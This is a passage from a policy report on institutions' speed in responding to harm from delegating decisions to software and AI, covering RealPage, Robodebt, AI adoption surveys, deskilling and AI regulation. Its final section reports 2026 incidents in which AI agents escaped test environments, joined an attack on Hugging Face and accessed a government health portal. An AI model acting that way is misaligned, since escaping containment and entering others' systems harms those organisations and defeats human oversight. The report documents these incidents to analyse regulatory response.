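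Even this reform wouldn't bring back human traders, because a person takes about a quarter of a second to react. The price bands don't bring them back either. Over 90% of the times a price reaches the edge of its band, it moves away in under five seconds, so programs respond before a person could think about it.

The response therefore made delegation safer but left it in place. That may be reasonable, since algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse, according to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020). As with workers' compensation, late rules still worked because they did not need to undo the practice. Rules that leave delegation in place would not help if delegation itself caused the harm, for example through a loss of skill.

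### RealPage and algorithmic rents

RealPage, a software company based in Texas, sells programs that recommend rents to landlords. Apartment managers used to set rents by phoning nearby buildings and tracking how quickly their own apartments rented. RealPage's programs had much better information. *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, a summary of the government's case by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how the programs allegedly drew data from the systems landlords use to manage leases and track payments. A landlord that subscribed handed over private records and received recommendations based partly on its competitors' records. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the government also alleged that the software had features that limited price cuts,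 and that RealPage held meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

Whether the landlords had in practice delegated their pricing depends on whether they checked each recommendation against local knowledge or approved most of them without looking. Former employees told the news organisation ProPublica that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommendations. RealPage disputes this and says that landlords always made the final decision. The Justice Department's complaint also described a setting that accepted recommendations automatically within limits.

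RealPage had sold software of this kind since the early 2000s. In 2017 it bought its main competitor, which roughly doubled the number of flats it priced to about three million, and the Justice Department let the purchase go ahead. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers, part of an administration that was then suing RealPage, estimated that landlords used such pricing for about one in ten American rental homes, and that it cost those tenants about $70 a month on average.

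Tenants had little chance of noticing, because a high rent looks the same whether demand or software has raised it. The practice became widely known only in October 2022, when ProPublica published an investigation, and tenants began suing within days. If the harm began with the 2017 expansion, the visibility lag was about five years, or longer if earlier versions of the software had the same effect.

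Officials needed no new law to act, because the Sherman Act of 1890 already banned agreements that restrain trade. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six property managers in January 2025. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). According to ProPublica, the company agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and to end the market surveys that collected such data. The settlement still lets it train its models on private data that is at least a year old. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), about three years and seven months after the investigation appeared.

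The litigation was still going on in early November 2026. The landlord LivCor had agreed to a judgment in June, also without admitting wrongdoing (Colorado Attorney General, *LivCor Consent Judgment*, 2026). Proposed terms for Willow Bridge, one of the largest apartment managers, would extend the limits to pricing tools that the company owns. In the tenants' own case, a federal court has approved the settlement (Strupp, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, 2026). Five attorneys general can still seek fines against RealPage and landlords, but not damages for their residents (Koenig, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, 2026). Washington, DC, has a separate case with no trial date, after a judge cancelled the one set for March 2027.

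San Francisco was the first city to ban rent-pricing software, in 2024, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City followed. New York State banned it in 2025. On 29 September 2026 a federal court stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing the part of the law aimed at landlords. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) explains that the judge read this part as forbidding a landlord even to follow a consultant's advice based on public data, and thought it probably restricted free speech more than necessary. The state has asked the court to reconsider, and the part aimed at software sellers remains in force. New Jersey's law, signed in July 2026, takes effect in July 2027.

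This record partly supports Dickinson and Frazier's preference for courts over early statutes. An old law produced a national settlement less than two years after the suit was filed, and a judge found that a newer, more specific law went too far. But the courts disagree about what the old law covers. In the summer of 2026, one federal appeals court revived claims against Atlantic City hotels that used a shared pricing program, which put it at odds with the appeals court for the western states. Landlords who use the same software may therefore face different rules in different parts of the country.

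Neither the settlement nor the state laws require a person to set the rent. The law firm Taft, writing for property owners in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, thinks landlords can carry on "mostly with business as usual". The government treated the shared data as the problem, and the software continues to run on different data. Changing the data may not be enough to restore competition. In simulations in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020), simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging any information. The simulations don't establish whether commercial rent software does the same in real housing markets.

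Competition works differently among these landlords than among the ten banks, which delegate to win customers from each other. If the government's allegations are right, a landlord gained more from the software when its competitors also used it, because then nobody cut prices. A landlord that stopped using it could undercut the rest and fill empty flats, so leaving should have been easier than it would be for a bank. But the software may also have been good at predicting demand, in which case a landlord that left would have lost those predictions.

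### Robodebt

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The calculation, called income averaging, spread the annual income in tax office records evenly over the year. The scheme used no machine learning.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the next six months. The system averages her income over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It therefore counts A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing and was entitled to benefits, and calculates that she owes money. Australian law sets benefits according to what a person earns in each fortnight, so an average can't establish a debt. To prove the system wrong, she has to find old payslips, sometimes from several years earlier.

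Officials used to ask employers for payroll records when the figures didn't match. The government began using averaging on a large scale in 2015, and in September 2016 it moved most of the process online with little human checking. The agency then sent about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many as it had previously sent in a year.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging alone did not satisfy the law. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a government inquiry later found that the scheme had been inconsistent with social security law from the start and that officials had known this. By this report's definitions, the visibility lag was therefore negative, and all of the delay was response lag.

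Complaints about Robodebt spread around the end of 2016. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, recommended clearer letters and better service but did not challenge the scheme's legality. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not change its practice. It also did not appeal, so no decision was published and other recipients had no way of learning that they could win. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not".

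A recipient, Deanna Amato, took her case to the Federal Court with help from a public legal service. In November 2019, days after announcing that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis. By then it had wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. A further class action settlement, approved in June 2026, brought the total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This total seems to include the refunds and cancelled debts.

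The royal commission into Robodebt, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", which Prime Minister Albanese quoted that day in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Parliament was still dealing with compensation in September 2026, when AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported a bill to exempt payments to about 125,000 people from tax.

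The government decided to stop Robodebt nearly three years after complaints about it became public, although stopping should have been easy. The agency had no competitor to lose business to, one government controlled the whole scheme, and staff still knew how to check a claim by hand. Once ministers decided to stop, an instruction was enough to make officials once again find evidence, such as payslips or bank statements, before raising a debt. But the government had included the expected recoveries in its budgets. It also held the legal advice, ran the scheme and chose whether to appeal. Removing competition therefore does not guarantee a quick response when the body that gains from delegation also controls the evidence against it.

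### What separated the three cases

| | High-frequency trading | RealPage | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of delegation | Half or more of US share trading by 2010 | About one rental home in ten by 2024 | About 20,000 letters a week from 2016 |
| Who could see the harm | Everyone, within minutes | Almost nobody before 2022 | Each recipient, and officials with the legal advice |
| Who gained | Trading firms, and investors in normal times | Landlords and RealPage | The government's budget |
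| From public evidence to first enforced measure | 5 weeks | About 2 years for a city ban, 3 years 7 months for the federal judgment | Almost 3 years |
| Could people still do the work? | Not at the market's speed | Yes | Yes, but on fewer cases |
| Did human decisions return? | No | Not as a requirement | Yes |

The Flash Crash drew the fastest response, but that response did not reduce delegation to algorithms. Regulators could act in five weeks partly because nobody had to give up a profitable practice. The victims also included large investors, and the losses appeared on every trading screen. Robodebt recipients were often poor, and each saw only one letter and could reasonably assume that the government had calculated the debt correctly. All 381,000 could see the harm in their own cases long before an institution acted on it, so evidence has little effect until someone with the power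 to act has a reason to use it.

The last row is weak evidence of lock-in. Delegation persisted in share trading and rent-setting, but nobody with power seriously tried to return either job to people. Regulators could have ordered every exchange to hold one slow auction an hour, and landlords could go back to phoning nearby buildings to ask about rents. Only the Australian government tried to reverse delegation. It succeeded, but its staff had kept their skills and no competitor stood to gain. A failed attempt would be much stronger evidence of a lock-in point, and none of the three cases includes one.

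Robodebt also shows a limit on returning decisions to people. Staff could do the work, but only at roughly the volume they had handled before automation. The government had grown used to sending 20,000 letters a week, and matching that by hand would have required many more staff. It accepted raising fewer debts instead. A bank that depended on approving thousands of loans an hour might not accept a similar drop.

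Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Unlike the other two, Robodebt had no competitors, but it also differed in its victims, its simple technology and its plain illegality. Any of these differences could explain why human decisions returned. The cases are also well documented because each became a scandal, the same bias that affects the histories of asbestos and lead. As with Robodebt, the response was slow in a fourth case. The Dutch tax authority, which also had no competitors, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring program, and years passed before the scandal brought down the government in January 2021.

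Each of these programs did one narrow job in a rich democracy with independent courts and a free press. None took over enough work to weaken voters or employees as a group, so these cases can test only in a small way Kulveit and colleagues' fear that delegation weakens the institutional response itself. The Australian government's decision not to appeal rulings that would have exposed its scheme did not depend on software.

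## How fast AI is being adopted and whether delegation can be undone

How long institutions have to respond depends on what share of decisions firms and governments have already delegated to AI, and on how fast that share is growing. No official statistic measures either. Economists and statistical agencies measure something easier, usually whether a business or a worker has used AI recently. Their estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in autumn 2026 range from about a quarter to more than half.

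People can use AI without using it heavily, and can use it heavily without delegating to it. An accountant who asks a chatbot to polish one letter a month uses AI, and one who works with it for hours every day uses it heavily, but neither has delegated the accounts to it.

### What the surveys measure

The US Census Bureau sends its business survey to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million. In September 2023 it began asking whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". That autumn, 3.8% said yes, according to the Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) put the share at about 9% by mid-2025.

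In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking whether a firm used AI "in any of its business functions", which also covers office work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms said yes between then and January. Much of the jump came from the new wording. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Across all firms it reached 21.7% in July 2026, according to an analysis of the Census data in *The AI Divide In Businesses* (Poets&Quants for Undergrads), and 24.6% in early October.

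The wording changed again on 19 October, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The bureau began using that name in its question, with a note giving the old one. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering yes fell to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Nobody has established that the new name caused these changes. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%.

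The headline figure also counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Bonney and colleagues find that weighting firms by their number of employees raises it from 18% to 32%. Only about one business in ten responded, so the result depends on how well the bureau's weighting corrects for nonresponse.

Surveys of workers give higher figures. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed Americans aged 18 to 64, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). The share saying yes rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 45.2% in May 2026 (Nordqvist, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, 2026). But the economists' own website, Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, gives 40.5% for August. That one low reading may be chance, but it is no higher than the figure from nine months earlier. In the euro area, the European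 Central Bank found that workers' use of AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds*, 2026).

Other estimates of AI use by businesses are also well above the Census figure. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That series appears to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are probably keener on new software than most businesses. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), Goldman Sachs found 86% adoption among 2,473 small-business owners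 who had attended its training programme, and these owners are hardly typical either. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) compares the Census series with another survey of firms and concludes that the gap is mostly due to measurement.

Heavy use is much rarer. Americans used generative AI for 5.3% of their working hours in August 2026, down from 6.3% in May. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The share of Americans using generative AI at work every day rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*.

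There is little data on delegation. *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of small and medium-sized European firms, in which 42% used AI or other software to help manage staff. Most said that people made the decisions, and only 2% said the decisions were fully automated. *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (MH&L) describes a survey for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, which found that half of small-business workers used AI and that 6% of those users, or about 3% of all small-business workers, automated workflows with minimal human involvement.

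Big companies may be further along. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's compilation, cites a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Smaller companies stayed at 22%. But a company can roll out agents widely and still require a person to approve everything they do. All of these surveys count people or firms, not decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues wanted measured.

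### The response window with measured rates

The Census series is the easiest to put into the response-window formula. If 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% did in July 2026, the logit of that share rose by 0.25 in eight months, or about 0.38 a year. At that rate the share would reach 50% in late 2029, about 3.4 years after July 2026. If harm had become visible in July 2026 and lock-in came at 50%, a law that took 3.3 years, as the EU's AI Act did, would have arrived about a month before lock-in.

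Rounding alone can overturn that result. The window is 2.6 years if the true shares were 17.5% and 22.5%, and 4.6 years if they were 18.5% and 21.5%. The next table repeats the calculation with other series and dates, always with lock-in at 50%.

| Series | Change | Growth rate per year | Years from last reading to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, all firms | 18% (Nov 2025) to 22% (July 2026) | 0.38 | 3.4 |
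| Census, all firms | 17.7% (Jan 2026) to 21.7% (July 2026) | 0.51 | 2.5 |
| Census, all firms | 18% (Nov 2025) to 24.6% (early Oct 2026) | 0.43 | 2.6 |
| Census, all firms, "Super Intelligence" wording | 18% (Nov 2025) to 24.2% (late Oct 2026) | 0.41 | 2.8 |
| Census, firms with 250 or more staff | about 30% (Feb 2026) to 40.7% (Oct 2026) | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| US workers, generative AI | 40.7% (Nov 2025) to 45.2% (May 2026) | 0.37 | 0.5 |
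| US workers, generative AI | 40.7% (Nov 2025) to 40.5% (Aug 2026) | about 0 | Never |
| US workers, daily use at work | 12.1% (Aug 2024) to 12.6% (Aug 2025) | 0.05 | 42 |
| Euro-area workers | 26% (2024) to 52% (2026) | 0.56 | Already past |

The four calculations for all firms agree fairly well, at 2.5 to 3.4 years. A law that took as long as the AI Act would be late under all of them except the first. The other series range from zero to four decades. Most of that spread comes from the choice of what to count, and more years of data would not remove it.

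The November 2025 change of wording helped raise the measured share of firms using AI from about 9% in mid-2025 to 18%. At a growth rate of 0.43 per year, that rise would take nearly two years.

None of these windows applies to delegation, because they count any firm that used AI even once in a fortnight. Suppose instead that delegation now stands at 2%, the European figure for full automation, and grows as fast as AI use does among American firms. It would reach 50% in a little over ten years at a rate of 0.38 a year, or in about five and a half years at the largest firms' rate of 0.71. The 2% is a rough starting point, since it describes the management of staff and counts firms instead of decisions. Delegation could also grow much faster than use, because firms that already use the software may only need to stop checking its output. The ten-year figure for delegation is therefore a guess,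 while the 3.4-year figure is a fairly good estimate for AI use.

### Does diffusion take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the spread of those products through the economy. Methods can improve quickly, but products can't spread faster than people and organisations change their habits, procedures and sometimes laws. Their main precedent is electric power, which brought factories little gain for nearly forty years after the first central power station because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulation already slows it there.

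If they are right, institutions have a long time to respond in most fields, and Thierer's confidence in muddling through looks reasonable. They also address the objection that surveys show wide use of AI. Around 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they estimate that this use took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

The case that AI is being adopted quickly rests partly on a comparison with computers. The share of American workers using a computer at work took 13 years to rise from 24.6% to 49.8%, according to the Economic Innovation Group. An estimate on the Harvard website is that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people have taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using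 leading systems every week. The share of working hours spent using AI has also risen. It was 5.3% in August 2026, 1.5 times the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for two years earlier.

But trying a chatbot is much quicker than reorganising a bank around one, and the newest evidence on reorganisation mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Bick, Blandin and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026). In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 86% of owners used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations.

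Software development is the strongest counterexample. About 8% of workers in the ECB survey used AI to write or fix code, and they reported saving almost eight hours a week, compared with a median of three hours for all users. In the McKinsey survey, about a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a software product because it could build its own with coding agents. This change in how companies work came within a few years of the first such tools.

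Adoption seems to have been fastest inside the AI companies. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. On a logistic curve, that is a growth rate of about 1.35 per year, close to the fastest case in the response-window table, where the odds doubled every six months. Even so, more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. These figures are employees' own estimates of how much they use their employer's product. They are also more than a year old, so the delegated share is probably higher by now.

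The speed at which AI laboratories adopt AI is a poor guide to how quickly banks or hospitals will. Laboratory staff understand the tools unusually well, programmers can often test in minutes whether code works, and few laws require a person to write it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that laboratories adopt AI quickly and still expect adoption in medicine or law to take decades.

The two sides disagree less about any particular line of work. Lock-in can happen in one industry before half the economy delegates. Loan officers could disappear from banking while farms and restaurants had hardly started delegating, and the national average would barely change. Bonney and colleagues found that 50–60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance already used AI, when the average for all firms was 18%. A legislature that waited until the average looked alarming could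 act too late for the industries that moved first.

The same holds between countries. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Mind the Gap*, by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, finds large gaps between the United States and Europe, and links them partly to how firms manage staff and whether firms encourage workers to use AI. A government where adoption is low could learn from harm elsewhere before its own firms had delegated much, so its visibility lag might be close to zero. But it may also have fewer officials able to act on what it learns.

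### Use that managers cannot see

Some of the difference between surveys of firms and surveys of workers comes from staff who use AI without telling their employer. At the end of 2025, firms that reported using AI employed 32% of workers, yet 40.7% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs. Even if everyone at those firms used it, that leaves nearly 9% of workers who used it at firms that answered no or did not know. They would be more than a fifth of all workers using AI, which is a rough lower bound. The true share could be lower because the two surveys cover slightly different people, with the Census Bureau leaving out government employees and self-employed people without staff. It could also be a good deal higher, because many employees of AI-using firms don't use it.

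For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water systems between December 2025 and April 2026. The law requires these operators to manage security risks closely and report cyber incidents. At 26 of the 27, interviewees said that staff used public AI tools without approval, and some estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did so. The one exception had blocked unapproved tools early. At the others, the practice began before managers supplied official tools and continued afterward, including among administrators with special access to computer systems. One interviewee admitted to preparing a technical report with an unapproved tool.

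Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe three ways this weakens oversight. Staff paste information into systems outside the organisation's control. Suppliers add AI features to software the organisation has already approved. Because nobody logs the use, investigators may be unable to work out how someone reached a decision.

The 80 or 90% is an impression, not a measurement, because the interviewees were managers estimating what their staff did. The researchers heard of no major incident and found no case in which AI acted on its own or controlled anything critical to safety. They therefore documented hidden use, which is at most informal delegation. Still, an engineer who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it has handed over a judgement, even if the organisation never formally assigned that judgement to AI.

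Unsanctioned use lengthens the visibility lag, because regulators depend largely on firms' reports, and firms can't report use they don't know about. It also weakens one of the cheapest early measures, a duty to record which decisions an AI system makes. That duty would cover a bank's official credit model but miss a loan officer who goes home and asks a chatbot about each applicant. Small firms have even less oversight of how employees use AI. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees could use it.

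### Firms that changed their minds

Most firms could still easily undo delegation to AI because they still have their staff. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of small-business owners using AI reported no change in their workforce and 6% reported cutting jobs.

Some firms that cut jobs have reversed the decision. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice program was now answering calls. The finance workers' union took the bank to the national workplace tribunal and said that call volumes were rising. In August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. An institution outside the bank responded within weeks, while everyone who knew how to do the work still worked there.

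The Swedish payments company Klarna took longer to reverse its delegation to AI, and reversed less of it. In early 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered the quality of service and that the company was hiring people again. Customers gained the option of talking to a person, but the assistant kept most of the work, and by late 2025 Klarna said it was doing the work of 853 agents.

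Regret is more common than either of these stories suggests. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, surveyed business leaders in 2025 and found that 39% had made staff redundant because of AI. More than half of those leaders thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. These figures don't measure how many firms then rehired anyone, and firms that wanted to reverse the cuts but couldn't are the least likely to announce it.

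Customer service is also an easy case for undoing delegation. A new agent can learn the job in weeks, and call centres constantly lose and replace staff, so people who can do the work are still available after one company stops hiring. Loan assessment and medical diagnosis, by contrast, take years to learn.

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2018) describes an older case in which reversal came after a longer wait. An accounting firm stopped using a program it had relied on for years to manage its clients' fixed assets, and only then discovered that its accountants had lost the skills the program had replaced. The staff managed to relearn the work. This is only one firm, and anyone could still look up the accounting rules, but the case shows that skill can disappear without anyone noticing until the software is gone.

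### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) uses records from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021. The system highlights suspected growths on the screen. After its introduction, whether a doctor had AI help depended on the date of the examination, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compares unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had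 each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the clinics introduced it | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

The unassisted adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, the odds of detecting an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the prompts become less attentive and less motivated when working without them.

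The study compares two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. The workload did change. The clinics carried out 1,382 of these examinations in the three months after the change, against 795 in the three months before, and a hurried doctor finds fewer growths. The table gives another reason for caution. Even with AI (last row), doctors found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it a few months earlier (first row). Lost skill might explain that if the doctors were relying on a mediocre tool, but so would busier clinics or healthier patients, and the gap is small enough to be chance.

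Three months is also a very short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. It seems more likely that they became less vigilant, and they might regain that vigilance within days of switching the system off. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, skill fades with disuse and learners can end up stuck with no skill, but these doctors still did nearly half of their examinations unaided, so they had plenty of practice. Reduced attention therefore explains the study's results at least as well as lock-in does.

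Measuring the detection rate some months after a clinic removes its AI system would help show whether delegation can be undone, but Budzyń and colleagues did not do this. If the rate returned to 28%, delegation would have done no lasting harm to the doctors' skills. If it stayed near 22%, a hospital that wanted to go back would have to retrain doctors who had already done thousands of examinations. A clinic could test this by switching the system off for one quarter in a few randomly chosen rooms. Doctors who trained with AI from the start would be harder to test because they have no earlier rate for comparison.

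## How quickly governments have responded to AI

China had binding rules on chatbots less than nine months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The European Union's rules on AI in lending and hiring bear more directly on delegation, but they will not apply until five years after that launch. The table shows how long the main laws took, counted from their formal proposal and from the launch of ChatGPT. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, and general-purpose models are those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.

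| Rule | Proposed | Applies from | Months since proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI services for the public | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 8.5 |
| California, frontier developers | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 37 |
| New York, frontier developers | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 49 |
| EU, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 | 26 |
| EU, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
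| EU, power to enforce those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| EU, high-risk uses such as credit and hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
| EU, high-risk AI inside regulated products | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises those models, could then only talk informally with developers. It gained the power to compel them in August 2026, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The response lag for these models therefore ended that month at the earliest. Older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

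The 63 months in the table overstate how long the EU took to respond to general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal contained no rules for them. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT had made such models well known, so 44 months, counted from ChatGPT's release, is the fairer figure.

That excuse does not apply to the high-risk rules, which were central to the proposal from the start. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to an article in the National Law Review. Legislators explained in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, that the technical standards companies need to comply with the rules were late, and so were the national authorities. Much of this delay therefore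 arose after the legislature had passed the original law. The postponement went from proposal to entry into force in only about eight months, six days before the original deadline.

Delegation to AI can grow considerably in sixteen months. If banks had delegated 20% of their credit decisions in August 2026 and the odds of delegation doubled every year, the share would be 39% by December 2027. If the odds doubled every two years, it would be 28%.

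The same regulation contains one of the EU's quickest responses, a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission used its powers over online platforms to send questions about such apps to Google, Apple and Meta.

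The length of that lag depends on the starting date, as it did with asbestos. It is more than seven years if counted from 2019, when DeepNude, an app that digitally undressed women, caused a scandal. Users of the chatbot Grok were making such images in large numbers in January 2026, and the lag from then was eleven months. Legislators already had a suitable bill in progress, and no respectable industry depended on the practice. They also did not ban the underlying technology. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows a company to sell a general image generator as long as it has reasonable safeguards against this use.

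### China and the American states

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect on 15 August. The regulator didn't need a new statute, because existing laws on cybersecurity and personal data already gave it the authority, and it had recently written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Companies also needed its approval before they could open a chatbot to the public. Baidu opened its chatbot to everyone on 31 August, so the rules took effect before most people in China could use such a product.

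A single agency that can act in four months can also censor that quickly, and much of the Chinese text concerns what chatbots may say. The rules also exclude organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, such as a Chinese bank that lets a model decide on loans internally.

California Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill in February 2024 that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it that September. A narrower bill, introduced in January 2025, became law and took effect in January 2026, 23 months after the first bill. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovering them. New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a 72-hour reporting deadline. Developers had to start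 registering with the state in November 2026, 20 months after the bill's introduction, and the law's main duties take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law.

The laws that passed quickly required little that did not already exist. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary, so California largely made an existing practice mandatory. China already had the agency and the approval process. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, need written standards, organisations qualified to check compliance, and working authorities in 27 countries. How much a government has to build seems to explain more of the difference in speed than how early it noticed the problem, since the EU will be the last to finish even though it started first.

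### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Separately, an agent accessed an Australian government health portal in June, and the government received a report of it 84 days later. The exact dates of these incidents make it possible to time each stage of the response, which is rarely possible with the histories of lead and asbestos. However, the incidents do not involve banks or ministries delegating to AI.

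In the best-documented case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 31 July | European Commission confirms talks with OpenAI and Anthropic | 20 |
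| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers | 22 |
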